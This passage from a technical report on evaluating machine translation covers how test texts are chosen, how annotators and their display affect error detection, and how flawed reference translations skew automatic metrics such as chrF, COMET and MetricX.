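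Sentinel avoids the most obvious form of this bias because it does not use the candidates' translations. But it was trained on earlier systems' scores, so its estimates may reflect those systems' weaknesses. Proietti and colleagues found that its estimates matched which texts were hard for one anonymous online service more closely than average, and which were hard for Gemini 1.5 Pro less closely. A test set chosen with Sentinel could therefore be unusually hard for the online service and easy for Gemini, although the difference may be due to chance.

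WMT's preference for segments with varied translations doesn't target any one system either. But it can drop segments in which every system makes the same mistake in the same words. Losing those segments matters little for ranking the systems but could make them all look better than they are.

### Unusual and garbled texts

Hard texts can be very different from what people normally translate. Zouhar and colleagues had a language model rate how natural their texts sounded. Ordinary WMT texts scored 92.9 out of 100, while texts invented from scratch to make a system fail scored 29.8. Real texts revised by the program scored 82.7, but they were less difficult than the invented ones. Some revisions were silly, such as one that turned "Heheh not one but three!" into a line ending in "!!!11!oneeleven".

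These milder revisions also show that lower scores do not necessarily separate systems better. When the program revised real texts to defeat all the systems together, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 scored 77.5, 78.3 and 78.0. Each lost more than 11 points, but the gap between the best and worst barely changed.

Selecting hard texts from a large collection of real writing, as WMT did, avoids the oddities of invented examples. But the sample still contains far more hard text than a typical user would submit, so its average score is a poor measure of everyday quality. This may not matter when choosing between two systems, since the evaluator only needs to know which is better. It does matter if one system is better on hard texts and the other on routine ones.

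Some texts are hard only because the source is badly written. A system that mistranslates a garbled sentence may have failed to guess what the writer meant, which is a different skill from translating. Sentinel does not seem to favour such texts. In the 2024 data, the texts it rated harder had, if anything, slightly fewer errors per word. But people had already vetted those texts, so this is weak evidence about raw web text, and WMT's manual check is still worthwhile.

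Sentinel strongly tends to rate long texts as difficult. Its difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with text length, compared with only 0.22 for difficulty based on human scores. An evaluator who simply picks the texts it rates hardest will therefore get too many long ones.

Speech is the hardest case to classify. It had the lowest scores in 2025, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the automatic transcripts. A company that subtitles videos needs a system that can cope with those errors, but for anyone else they make a good translator look worse than it is.

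### Building a mixed test set

An evaluator can deal with most of these problems by including both hard and ordinary texts and recording which are which. The proportions below are only examples.

1. Collect recent texts of the kinds the systems will have to translate, in roughly the proportions in which users will submit them. Remove any text that a competent reader of the source language can't make sense of, but keep ordinary typing mistakes if users make them.
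2. Sort the texts by kind and length, then rank each group with an estimator that does not rely on any candidate's translations.
3. Label the hardest quarter of each group "hard" and the rest "ordinary". With a budget of 200 segments, draw 140 at random from the hard texts and 60 from the ordinary ones.
4. Test the selection on a few systems that are not candidates. If they all score near the top or bottom of the scale, or if their scores hardly differ, change the selection before any candidate translates it. Don't use the difficulty estimator for this check, because, as *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) points out, that would be circular.
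5. Put instructions and file formats in a separate part of the test with its own score. For speech, give every system the same transcript, or report results with and without a corrected one.
6. Report the hard and ordinary scores separately, then combine them using their shares of the original pool, not of the test set.

The last step can change which system an evaluator should choose. Suppose system A scores 80 on the hard texts and 95 on the ordinary ones, and system B scores 76 and 97. Of the 200 segments, 70% are hard, so a simple average puts A ahead, 84.5 to 82.3. Only a quarter of the texts in the original pool are hard, and weighting the scores to match that share puts B ahead, 91.75 to 91.25. A business that translates routine notices might reasonably pick B, while one whose texts are mostly like the hard ones should pick A.

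## Choosing annotators and what to show them

Hard texts distinguish between strong systems only if annotators notice the systems' errors. Anyone who reads German and English should catch the mistranslation of "cancelled" as "delayed" in the train notice, but most errors that leading systems still make are harder to see. The number of errors found depends heavily on who the annotators are, how long they spend, and what else they see on the screen.

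### Expertise and time

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, by a team from the Russian technology company Yandex and Together AI, reports the widest gap between groups of annotators. The team took 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 test set, each with a human translation into Russian and one from each of the seven top-rated systems. It recruited 13 professional translators with degrees in translation or linguistics. Candidates had to take a test in correcting translations and checking facts, then pass an interview.

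The translators used a new protocol called RATE. For each error, they chose a type and a severity from 1 to 5. They then gave every translation separate scores out of 100 for accuracy (how faithfully it conveys the source) and fluency (how natural and grammatical it is). For comparison, a larger group of in-house evaluators scored the same translations with ESA. These evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they did not need a degree or experience in translation. Both groups saw all eight translations of a segment at once.

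| | WMT's annotators | In-house evaluators | Professional translators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per segment and system | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment (severity 4 or 5 in RATE) | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Clusters, by average score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters, by weighted error count | 4 | 5 | 8 |

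On these segments, WMT's scores put seven of the eight translations in one cluster, and using WMT's full Russian test set added only one more cluster. The translators' scores split the same eight into seven clusters. The translators marked about eight times as many major errors as WMT's annotators, so their long error lists were not mainly pedantry. The in-house evaluators found almost as many major errors as the translators, so the extra errors the translators found beyond theirs were mostly minor.

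More clusters don't prove that a ranking is right, because an annotator who consistently dislikes one system's style will also separate it cleanly from the others. But the rankings here mostly agree. WMT's averages put the bottom four systems in the same order as the translators' averages, and the in-house evaluators had the same top three as the translators. So for most of the table, the extra time increased confidence in an order that WMT's annotators had already found. The order changed mainly at the top, where the human translation rose from third to first, 0.07 points ahead of a system called Dubformer.

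The human translation ranked first, but it did not lead on accuracy, where it scored 80.8, behind Dubformer (83.7) and Claude 3.5 (82.4). It led on fluency with 87.1, three points ahead of Dubformer. WMT's single ESA score, which mainly reflects meaning, could not show this difference between fluency and accuracy.

Kocmi and colleagues presented ESA as a way to get MQM's quality without paying for MQM experts. The in-house evaluators' results partly support this claim, because they used ESA, were not required to have training in translation, and still marked five times as many errors as WMT's annotators. But they also took more than four times as long, so ESA seems to need annotators who spend more than half a minute on a paragraph, though they may not have to be experts.

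It is hard to say how much of the difference came from skill, because the translators differed from WMT's annotators in training, pay, protocol, time and number of translations on the screen. The team could not afford to have the same people use every protocol. The results also cover only one language pair and systems from 2024. Yandex had its own system in the ranking. That system came fifth by average score with both WMT's annotators and the translators, so the new scores did not improve its rank. But it would benefit from the team's argument for giving fluency more weight, since it ranked third on fluency and sixth on accuracy.

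*Beyond Prompts*, a follow-up from Yandex, separates some of these factors. Three expert linguists each annotated 600 English–Russian translations with RATE. The researchers used the annotations of two experts as the standard, then measured how many of the errors marked there were also found by the third expert, by evaluators without formal training in translation, and by WMT's annotators.

| Annotators | Display | Experts' errors found | Severe errors found | Pairs of translations ranked as the experts ranked them |
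| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third expert | side by side | 46.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Evaluators without translation training | side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Evaluators without translation training | one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT's annotators | standard ESA | 12.3% | 26.6% | 42.7% |

Showing evaluators two translations side by side raised the share of errors they found by 7.5 points, and expertise added another 7.5. The share was 19.5 points higher for evaluators who saw one translation at a time than for WMT's annotators, who also saw one at a time. That difference is larger than the other two combined. It reflects several changes at once, including the protocol and the selection of annotators, but it suggests that organisers can improve a campaign considerably without hiring linguists.

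In the top row of the table, an expert working carefully found fewer than half of the errors that another expert had marked. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports similar disagreement in WMT's 2023 MQM data. It measures agreement with F1, which is 1 when two annotators mark all the same passages and 0 when they share none. When any overlap counted as a match, F1 was 0.51 for all errors, 0.45 for major ones and 0.33 for minor ones. It was 0.10 for which segments contained no error. The low agreement on minor errors matters because they increasingly separate the best systems.

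Researchers noticed the effect of expertise when human translation was still clearly better than machine translation. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank the translations behind Microsoft's parity claim for Chinese to English. The professionals ranked the human version much higher, while the researchers saw no significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.254 against 0.130. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, measured how showing whole articles affects judgments. When judging how well each version conveyed the source, professional translators preferred the machine's for about 50% of single sentences but only 37% of articles. Some errors are visible only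 across sentences. In one article, the machine had given the same app three different names.

That system translated each sentence separately, but a current language model can process the whole article, so showing annotators the context no longer necessarily favours the human translator. Annotators still need the context to tell whether either translator was consistent. Läubli and colleagues later recommended that any test of parity use professional translators as annotators and show them whole documents.

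### Showing several translations at once

Zouhar and colleagues designed contrastive ESA, the side-by-side version that WMT now uses, for contests with too many systems to fit on one screen.

The annotator starts with a six-step tutorial. Each screen then shows one source document, with its video or screenshot if it has one, and usually two to four translations divided into segments. Suppose the document is the train notice and the three columns begin "The night train to Vienna is cancelled today", "Today's overnight service to Vienna will not run" and "The night train to Vienna is delayed today". A tired annotator who saw only the last version might accept it because it reads well. An annotator who sees all three notices that the last one differs and checks the German again.

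The annotator marks "delayed" as a major error and then scores each version. The first two might get 95 or 100. The third might get 35, since the guidelines reserve 25 to 40 for text that confuses the message and needs a major rewrite. Annotators can return to earlier screens and change their marks, for instance after noticing a kind of mistake they had missed.

The scores are absolute, so a system's result is the average of its scores. In older methods, annotators ranked the translations on the screen. When each screen showed translations from only some of the systems, organisers often needed a statistical model to compare systems that had never appeared on the same screen.

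Zouhar and colleagues tested the protocol on 97 English segments from WMT's 2025 test set, each with ten Japanese translations, one of them human. The annotators were professional translators. For each document, an annotator saw all the translations with the same number per screen, which was one, two, three or four. Two translations appeared twice to check whether annotators would give them the same scores again, and a separate group of annotators repeated the whole exercise.

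| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Average gap when one annotator scored the same text twice | Errors marked per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing three translations per screen instead of one cut annotation time by 31%, probably because the annotator reads the source once for all three. The gap between two annotators' scores for the same text also fell from 20 points to 17. Zouhar and colleagues recommend three for these reasons. But annotators were no more consistent with their own earlier scores, and the ranking from a random part of the data matched the full ranking only slightly more closely (0.813 against 0.802, where 1 is a perfect match).

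The number of errors marked fell from 1.9 to 1.5 per segment, so some of the time saved may have come from annotators looking less carefully. In *Beyond Prompts*, by contrast, a side-by-side display helped evaluators find more errors. RATE requires evaluators to give every error a type and a severity on a five-point scale, which may discourage skimming, but nobody has tested that explanation.

A smaller trial suggests that the choice of annotators matters more than the number of translations they see at once. It compared ordinary ESA with a version that used the new guidelines and scale but still showed one translation at a time. The new version reduced the gap between annotators from 15.9 points to 13.4, although it took slightly longer. These annotators spent 167 seconds on a segment and marked 3.5 errors. In the main trial, other annotators with the same display and source texts took 78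 seconds and marked 1.9. The small trial covered only four of the ten translations, which may account for part of the difference.

### Does the display change the result?

Showing translations together could introduce its own biases, and Zouhar and colleagues tested for three, including position bias and similarity bias. Scores hardly differed between columns, which suggests little position bias. To test for similarity bias, they compared the scores the same system's output received when the translations beside it were worded similarly and when they were not. An annotator who finds a mistake in one translation might look for it in similar ones, but the average effect on scores was only −0.2 points.

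The test for quality bias compared strong and weak neighbours instead of similar and dissimilar ones. Strong neighbours lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, and by as much as 1.4 points on one of the measures for three-column screens. These effects are small compared with the 19 points between the best and worst systems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb were only 0.6 points apart. Random grouping spreads the effect evenly over all the systems, but always showing the same three together would not.

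The human translation's rank did change with the display:

| Translations per screen | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Command A | Claude 4 | Human rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 81.2 | tied for 4 |
| 3 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 78.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 3 |

The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw it alone and third when they saw three translations, and its gap to the top score narrowed from 4.9 points to 1.9. This may be because annotators distrust a free but correct translation when they see it alone, and accept it more readily once they have seen how much translations can vary. However, almost every score rose when annotators saw more translations, and the weakest system, Laniqo, gained more than the human translation did. The change of two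 places may also be chance, since the test had only 97 segments and the entries were a point or so apart. WMT's annotators had ranked the human Japanese translation first in 2025, on a larger set of texts that included fiction. A buyer who read only one of these three results would think the question more settled than it is.

Side-by-side MQM, an earlier method that shows two translations per screen, shifted the result for a human translation in the opposite direction. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested it on news from WMT 2023, translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. For each language pair, they chose five pairs of translations of similar quality. The same three professional translators judged each pair with ordinary MQM, with side-by-side MQM, and by choosing the better version.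 In the German data, ordinary MQM put the human translation significantly ahead of GPT-4's (p = 0.037). With side-by-side MQM, the lead almost disappeared (p = 0.41). When annotators only chose the better version, it was significant again (p = 0.027). These experiments therefore don't show that side-by-side displays consistently favor either human or machine translations.

They do show more clearly why such displays reduce noise. Suppose two systems both write "delayed" in the train notice, and an annotator who sees the translations an hour apart catches the error only once. Under MQM, one system loses 5 points and the other loses none for the same mistake. Song and colleagues found that annotators using ordinary MQM marked such shared errors consistently 27% of the time in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. When annotators saw the translations side by side, the figures were 68% and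 79%.

Only part of that gain comes from the display. The annotators did the ordinary MQM work in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024, with a year of other projects in between. Their consistency also rose for pairs of systems whose translations were never shown together, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons had sharpened the annotators' standards. A year of practice could have had the same effect, and if it did, the display accounts for only about half of the improvement.

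Annotators who saw two translations side by side also gave them tied scores more often (17% of Chinese–English segments instead of 7%), as one would expect if many of the small differences in ordinary MQM are due to chance in how annotators mark errors. They also marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English, and a check of 50 segments confirmed that they had missed many of these the first time. The researchers estimate that having annotators just choose the better translation costs about a third less than MQM. This method produced the same order in nine of the ten comparisons, and the difference in the tenth was not significant. But it does not record what went wrong, and annotators agreed with one another less than in side-by-side MQM.

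### Help from machines and colleagues

Annotators spend much of their time searching for errors, and a program can do some of this searching in advance. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 highlight likely errors in German translations before professional translators saw them. The translators could delete, change or add highlights, and then chose the ESA score themselves.

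The annotators finished a segment in 52 seconds instead of 58. The average segment ended up with 1.63 marked errors instead of 0.45, so the time per error fell from 71 seconds to 31. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7. Agreement between annotators, measured by rank correlation, rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and agreement with their own scores two months later rose from 0.22 to 0.49.

Annotators who see the same suggestions will tend to agree whether or not the suggestions are right, so the rise in agreement is weak evidence of quality. The assisted scores also matched those from a separate expert MQM campaign somewhat more closely than the unassisted scores did, which is better evidence.

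Annotators who are shown errors highlighted by a machine may stop looking for others themselves. To test for this, Zouhar and colleagues replaced a few words of some translations with nonsense and left it unhighlighted. In one example, a sentence about a postponed meeting mentioned squirrels. Assisted annotators marked the nonsense in 71% of cases and unassisted ones in 56%, so the highlights had not made them less alert to what the machine missed, though both groups overlooked a surprising amount. However, assisted annotators scored the spoiled version below the original less often (76% of the time against 86%).

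*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) ran the opposite test, checking whether annotators would accept false error marks. Professional annotators received a translation already marked with MQM errors and revised the marks without being told whose they were. In one document per language pair, the researchers had added false marks for major errors at random places where none of three earlier annotators had found an error. The annotators left 13% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Most annotators did better than those averages, but one left 79% unchanged. Over-trust was therefore mostly limited to a few annotators, and an organiser can use the same test to identify them.

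For the rest of the material, the marks came from the annotators themselves, from a colleague, or from one of two automatic tools:

| Source of the first marks | Marks kept unchanged | New errors added, relative to the number already marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same annotator | 81% and 83% | 30% and 41% |
| A colleague | 62% and 67% | 59% and 55% |
| An automatic tool | 48% and 48% | 174% and 202% |

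(The first figure in each cell is for Chinese–English and the second for English–German.)

Even annotators who reviewed their own work added about a third more errors to their original annotations, so a second pass is useful mainly for finding what the first one missed. A second pass also made independent groups of annotators agree more often on which of two translations was better. In English–German, agreement was 57% between two single passes and about 65% between two revised ones.

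Starting from automatic marks improved agreement less dependably than starting from a colleague's marks. Riley et al. measured how well each kind of annotation agreed with another annotator's self-revised marks. In English–German, starting from automatic marks raised agreement from 59.8% to 63.2%, close to the 64.1% reached with a colleague's marks. In Chinese–English, it raised agreement only from 52.8% to 53.0%, compared with 55.3% with a colleague's marks. Annotators worked 12% faster with automatic marks in Chinese–English and 2% faster in English–German.

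These tools are now old, and the best LLM judges in *Beyond Prompts* found more of the errors that experts had marked than another expert did. Better suggestions save more work, but they also give annotators less reason to doubt the next one. Suggestions can also reflect the biases of the model that made them. In the GPT-4 experiment, both the tool and the assisted annotators ranked GPT-4's own translations first. Zouhar and colleagues warn about this and suggest combining suggestions from two different models. They also advise against using assisted annotations to test automatic metrics, because the annotations are already biased towards one metric.

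Their other way to save money, skipping segments where GPT-4 finds no errors, needs even more care when systems are strong. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of segments, and annotators added none in 88% of those. Skipping all of these segments would have changed the order of only one pair of systems. But the annotators who judged them clean had already seen that GPT-4 found nothing. With very good systems, these segments are also where the remaining errors are likely to be. An organiser who skips them should still have people check a random sample, without telling them that GPT-4 found no errors in it.

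### Spending a fixed budget

In 2021, Freitag and colleagues estimated that MQM costs about one dollar per segment with three annotators, though they noted that the cost varies widely. A dollar would not pay for three professionals to spend six minutes each on a segment, so anyone who wants annotators to take that much time has to score fewer segments.

The Yandex figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose an evaluator has eight translations to compare and enough money for 100 hours of work at the ordinary rate. Yandex paid its professional translators double, so the same money buys 50 hours of their time. Using the median times:

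| Annotators | Hours | Segments scored in all eight versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the pace of WMT's annotators | 100 | about 1,320 |
| At the pace of the in-house evaluators | 100 | about 305 |
| At the pace of the professional translators | 50 | about 60 |

The fast option covers many segments, but in the Russian data a larger test set only raised the number of clusters the WMT annotators separated from two to three. The professional option covers too few. The translators separated seven clusters using 497 segments, and with 60 the random error in each average would be nearly three times as large. Careful bilingual evaluators probably offer the best value for a plain ranking. They separated six clusters and found nearly as many major errors as the translators, at about a fifth of the cost per segment. Professional translators are worth their price when the question is about fluency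 or minor errors, or when the leading candidates are still tied after a first round.

Repeating annotations is a poor use of money if the goal is only to rank systems. When Yandex had three in-house evaluators score every segment instead of one, the number of clusters stayed at six. At WMT 2026, Kanojia and colleagues counted more than one annotation for only 19% of the combinations of segment and system. A second pass over a sample is enough to measure how far annotators disagree. Revising everything makes sense when the marks are the product, for example as training data for a metric or a list of faults for developers to fix. In that case, the reviser should be a colleague.

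The display is easy to change. If there are two candidates, an evaluator can show both on every screen. If there are more, showing three per screen in random groups is a reasonable default, provided the same annotator scores every candidate's version of a document. If the budget requires automatic suggestions, they should come from a model unrelated to any candidate. These suggestions lower scores by several points, so they should appear for all the candidates or none.

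Before committing the budget, the evaluator should run a pilot of perhaps 20 segments that includes a few planted errors and, if annotators will see suggestions, a few false suggestions. An annotator who misses most of the planted errors or accepts most of the false suggestions should not work on the rest. The evaluator can also use the pilot's timings to estimate how many segments the budget will cover, which is safer than relying on median times from another language pair.

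## Deciding whether to use a reference

Evaluators who can't afford annotators for every comparison use automatic metrics, and most of the common ones need a reference translation. The reference is now often worse than the output, so evaluators have to decide whether to improve it, add more references, or use none.

### Why a reference becomes a ceiling

A metric that measures closeness to the reference gives its highest possible score to the reference itself. A better translation has to differ from the reference somewhere, and it loses points wherever it does. Suppose a careless translator turns *Der Nachtzug nach Wien fällt heute aus* into "The night train to Venice is delayed today", with the wrong city and the wrong news. A simple metric then counts the words that each candidate shares with this reference:

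| | Translation | Major errors | Words shared with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | The night train to Venice is delayed today | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Candidate A | The night train to Venice is cancelled today | 1 | 7 of 8 |
| Candidate B | The night train to Vienna is cancelled today | 0 | 6 of 8 |

Candidate B is the only correct translation, but it scores lowest because each correction leaves it with one fewer word in common with the reference. "The night bus to Venice is delayed tomorrow" repeats both of the reference's errors and adds two more, yet it also shares six words with the reference. The metric penalizes two corrections as much as two new mistakes.

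When systems were weak, most differences between their output and the reference were the system's errors, so closeness to the reference was a reasonable measure of quality. It is much less reliable when systems are strong and the references often contain errors themselves.

But a flawed reference does not always reverse a ranking. If neither candidate repeats its mistakes, both lose the same points and their order depends on the rest of the sentence. Candidate A beats B only because it has "Venice", as the reference does. The danger is therefore greatest when one system tends to make the same mistakes as the reference, as it will if the reference began as that system's output.

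Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) report a case like this from Amazon in *StalePO*. Their references were post-edits of an older translation system's output. They trained a newer language model to translate into Hindi using several methods, including one that taught it to imitate the post-edits. Another method, StalePO, used the difference between the old output and its correction without treating the correction as an example to imitate. An LLM judge then applied seven pass-or-fail checks to each segment, covering qualities such as style, fluency and accuracy.

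| Model | Change in segments passing all seven checks | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 37.4 | 55.6 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate the post-edits | +1.8 points | 45.8 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| StalePO | +14.9 points | 36.4 | 52.2 | 82.9 |

StalePO improved the translations most but had the worst BLEU, chrF and COMET scores of the eight models tested. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and confirmed an improvement of 13.8 points. Much of the improvement came from vocabulary. Amazon's style guide asks for everyday Hindi, such as the English word "enter" in Hindi spelling, but the post-editors had often kept the older system's formal word.

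The translators also found that the share of StalePO's segments passing the accuracy check was 3.5 points lower, mostly because of minor untranslated passages, so a slightly lower metric score was justified. But a developer who relied on BLEU would have chosen the imitator, which had barely improved.

### Planting errors in references

For their REBEAL benchmark, Kim and colleagues planted errors in references and measured how the errors affected metrics. They started with 705 English segments and their post-edited references in German, Chinese and Korean. Rule-based programs made five of the seven kinds of corrupted reference. GPT-5.5 made the other two, by adding or removing a negation and by replacing names with others of the same type. Native speakers compared a sample of clean references with their corrupted versions and preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time.

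Kim and colleagues then scored the same translation against the clean reference and against the corrupted one, using eight metrics. Three of these are reference-free, so their scores could not change. For the other five, the main measure is the violation rate:

ν = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*M*(*h*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) < *M*(*h*ᵢ, *r̃*ᵢ)]

Here *h*ᵢ is the translation of segment *i*, *r*ᵢ the clean reference, *r̃*ᵢ the corrupted one, and *M* the metric's score, with higher meaning better. The bracket counts as 1 if the translation scores higher against the corrupted reference and as 0 otherwise. The violation rate is the average over all *N* segments, so a good metric should be close to 0. The results, averaged over the three languages, were:

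| Error planted in the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled or missing characters | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Source words left untranslated | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Reference in a third language | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring segment instead of the right one | 0% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
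| Negation added or removed | 6% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Names swapped | 98% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 23% |

(BERTScore compares the two texts through a neural network's representation of their words. The three metrics to its right are trained on human judgements.)

Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects swapped names, but a change of names alone can hardly explain their figures. If a translation says "Vienna", changing "Vienna" to "Venice" in the reference should reduce the characters the two share. Yet chrF rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. It also rose more when fewer names changed, by 49 points at the lowest level of corruption and 33 at the highest.

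An example in the paper suggests a reason. The clean German reference reads *Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden*, and the version with a swapped name reads *Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden*. The two differ in far more than a name. The names may have been swapped in a different translation that was already close to the system's output, which would raise chrF regardless of the names. If so, the 98% mostly reflects that difference in wording, and the rates for the trained metrics are unreliable too. The experiment needs repeating with names swapped in the clean reference itself.

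The same doubt applies to part of the ranking result. Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems with clean and corrupted references and counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. Swapped names reversed six to eight pairs under chrF and one to three under the two trained metrics, XCOMET and MetricX. References in a third language reversed at most one pair under chrF and three or four under the trained metrics. The other five kinds of error reversed no more than two pairs.

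The third-language result is more trustworthy. A plausible cause is that trained metrics use multilingual networks, which can match a German translation with a Spanish reference that means the same. That tolerance makes some sense, but it disturbed the rankings. An automatic language check on the references would prevent this.

Low violation rates elsewhere in the table don't rule out large scoring errors, because the rate counts only the cases where a bad reference raises the score. When a neighbouring segment was added to the reference, MetricX had a violation rate of 0%, but its estimate of the translation's errors rose by 7.2 points on a 25-point scale, even though the translation had not changed. That increase is larger than the MQM penalty for a major error. An ideal metric would have used the source and ignored the extra segment.

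Kim and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors. They scored one of WMT's two German translations from 2024 against the other, using only the 288 segments in which the scored translation had no marked errors. Its average chrF was 59.9 when the reference also had no marked errors and 52.2 when it had some. The score from CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, so some of the drop in chrF may come from harder source texts, which would cause problems for both translators and metrics.

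### How much metrics use the source

COMET, XCOMET and MetricX take both the source and the reference as input, so they could in principle score a correct translation highly even when the reference is wrong. To test how far they do this, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated example.

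| Metric | Original score | With an unrelated source | With an unrelated reference | Effect of the reference relative to the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 10.4 times |
| XCOMET | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.5 times |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 times |

COMET scores fell by only about 0.04 points when the source was wrong but the translation matched the reference, and by almost half when the source was right but the reference was wrong. Both changes strongly affect XCOMET and MetricX scores. MetricX was about equally sensitive to the source and the reference for translation out of English (a ratio of 0.99), but for translation into English the reference had 1.7 times the effect of the source.

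The experiment shows that these metrics depend more on the reference than a test of faithfulness should, but not that they ignore the source, so the paper's title is too broad. An unrelated reference is also a much cruder fault than a wrong name or a clumsy phrase, and the ratios don't show how many points a correct translation loses when the reference has one of these smaller faults. In real training data the source and the reference nearly always match, so a metric has little chance to learn which to follow when they conflict. Gain and colleagues suggest training metrics on deliberate mismatches and having LLM judges compare the translation with the source before they see any reference.

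### Better references, or more of them

Paying for a better reference can improve a metric's agreement with human judgements, but the best translation is not necessarily the most useful reference. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, tested four Czech translations of English news. Two came from ordinary agencies, one from a higher-quality agency, and one from translation scholars, whose version was the best and most expensive. They used each as the reference for six metrics and measured how well the metrics' scores for segments agreed with human judgements. The average correlation was 0.129 and 0.141 with the ordinary agencies' translations, 0.154 with the better agency's, and 0.147 with the scholars'.

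The scholars had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, so literal machine output matched their translation less closely. The systems dated from 2020, and today's more fluent output might match it better. But the result shows that the best translation to read is not necessarily the best reference.

Using several references helped more. Averaging each metric's scores over all four human translations raised the correlation to 0.166, and in a larger pool the gains continued up to about seven references.

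Averaging scores over several references helps if most of them are right about the disputed point. In the train notice example, suppose the evaluator adds a correct reference that matches candidate B word for word. A, B and a copy of the flawed reference then tie with an average of 7 shared words. With two such correct references, B leads with 7.33, followed by A with 7 and the copy with 6.67. Taking the highest score instead of the average gives full marks to both B and a copy of the flawed reference. Real references also differ in harmless ways, which is another reason to have several.

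Post-editing can make a reference better or worse, depending on the text the editor starts from. When professional translators revised the four human references, the average correlation rose by 0.025 for the weakest reference and by 0.002 for the scholars' reference. Revision is therefore worth paying for when a reference is weak, but hardly when it is excellent. Post-editing a machine translation, as was done at Amazon, produces a reference that favours the system that wrote the draft and similar systems.

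That closeness becomes an advantage if people post-edit every candidate's output separately. Zouhar and Bojar note that every mismatch with such a reference then indicates an error. In the train notice, the editor would change two words in a copy of the flawed reference, one in A and none in B, which would rank the three correctly. But the editor has to find the errors in every system's output, so this is really human evaluation and costs about as much.

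Unedited machine translations work better as references for some metrics than for others. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human references for 2021 systems with other systems' translations in which annotators had marked no errors. Segment-level correlation with human scores fell by about 20% for chrF but only 3% for COMET. To check whether training on human judgements was responsible, they compared one metric before and after such training. Its correlation fell by 4.9% before the training and 2.3% after it. Bias towards related systems remains a risk. At WMT 2026, chrF ranked systems about as well with machine-made references as with human ones, but Kanojia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which produced 23% of the machine-made references, came first by chrF and only eighth with annotators.

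To rank systems, an evaluator with a fixed budget should buy two or three competent from-scratch translations from independent translators before paying for one exceptional version. The price can vary across the test set, since Zouhar and Bojar found that mixing segments from cheaper and more expensive agencies did not harm any metric.

### Letting a translation beat the reference

Another remedy is to keep the reference but score each translation relative to it, so that a translation better than the reference can get a positive score. Noh and colleagues proposed such a method, RESUME, in 2024, and Kim and colleagues list it among attempts to reduce the bias from references.

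The simplest way to compare translations with a reference is to subtract its score from theirs. In the train notice, the reference has an MQM penalty of 10, candidate A has 5 and candidate B has 0, so A is 5 points better than the reference and B is 10 points better. B still leads A by 5 points, as it did before the subtraction. Subtracting the same number from every system's score on a segment can show whether a system beats the human translation, but it can't change which of two systems wins.

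The subtraction also needs a judge that can find the reference's errors. If the score measures closeness to the reference, the reference gets the maximum, so no candidate can score above zero after the subtraction. A metric trained to compare a translation with the reference directly could change the ranking, but only if it can detect from the source that "Venice" is wrong. Kim and colleagues say that neither improving references nor removing them has consistently outperformed ordinary reference-based evaluation.

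### Doing without

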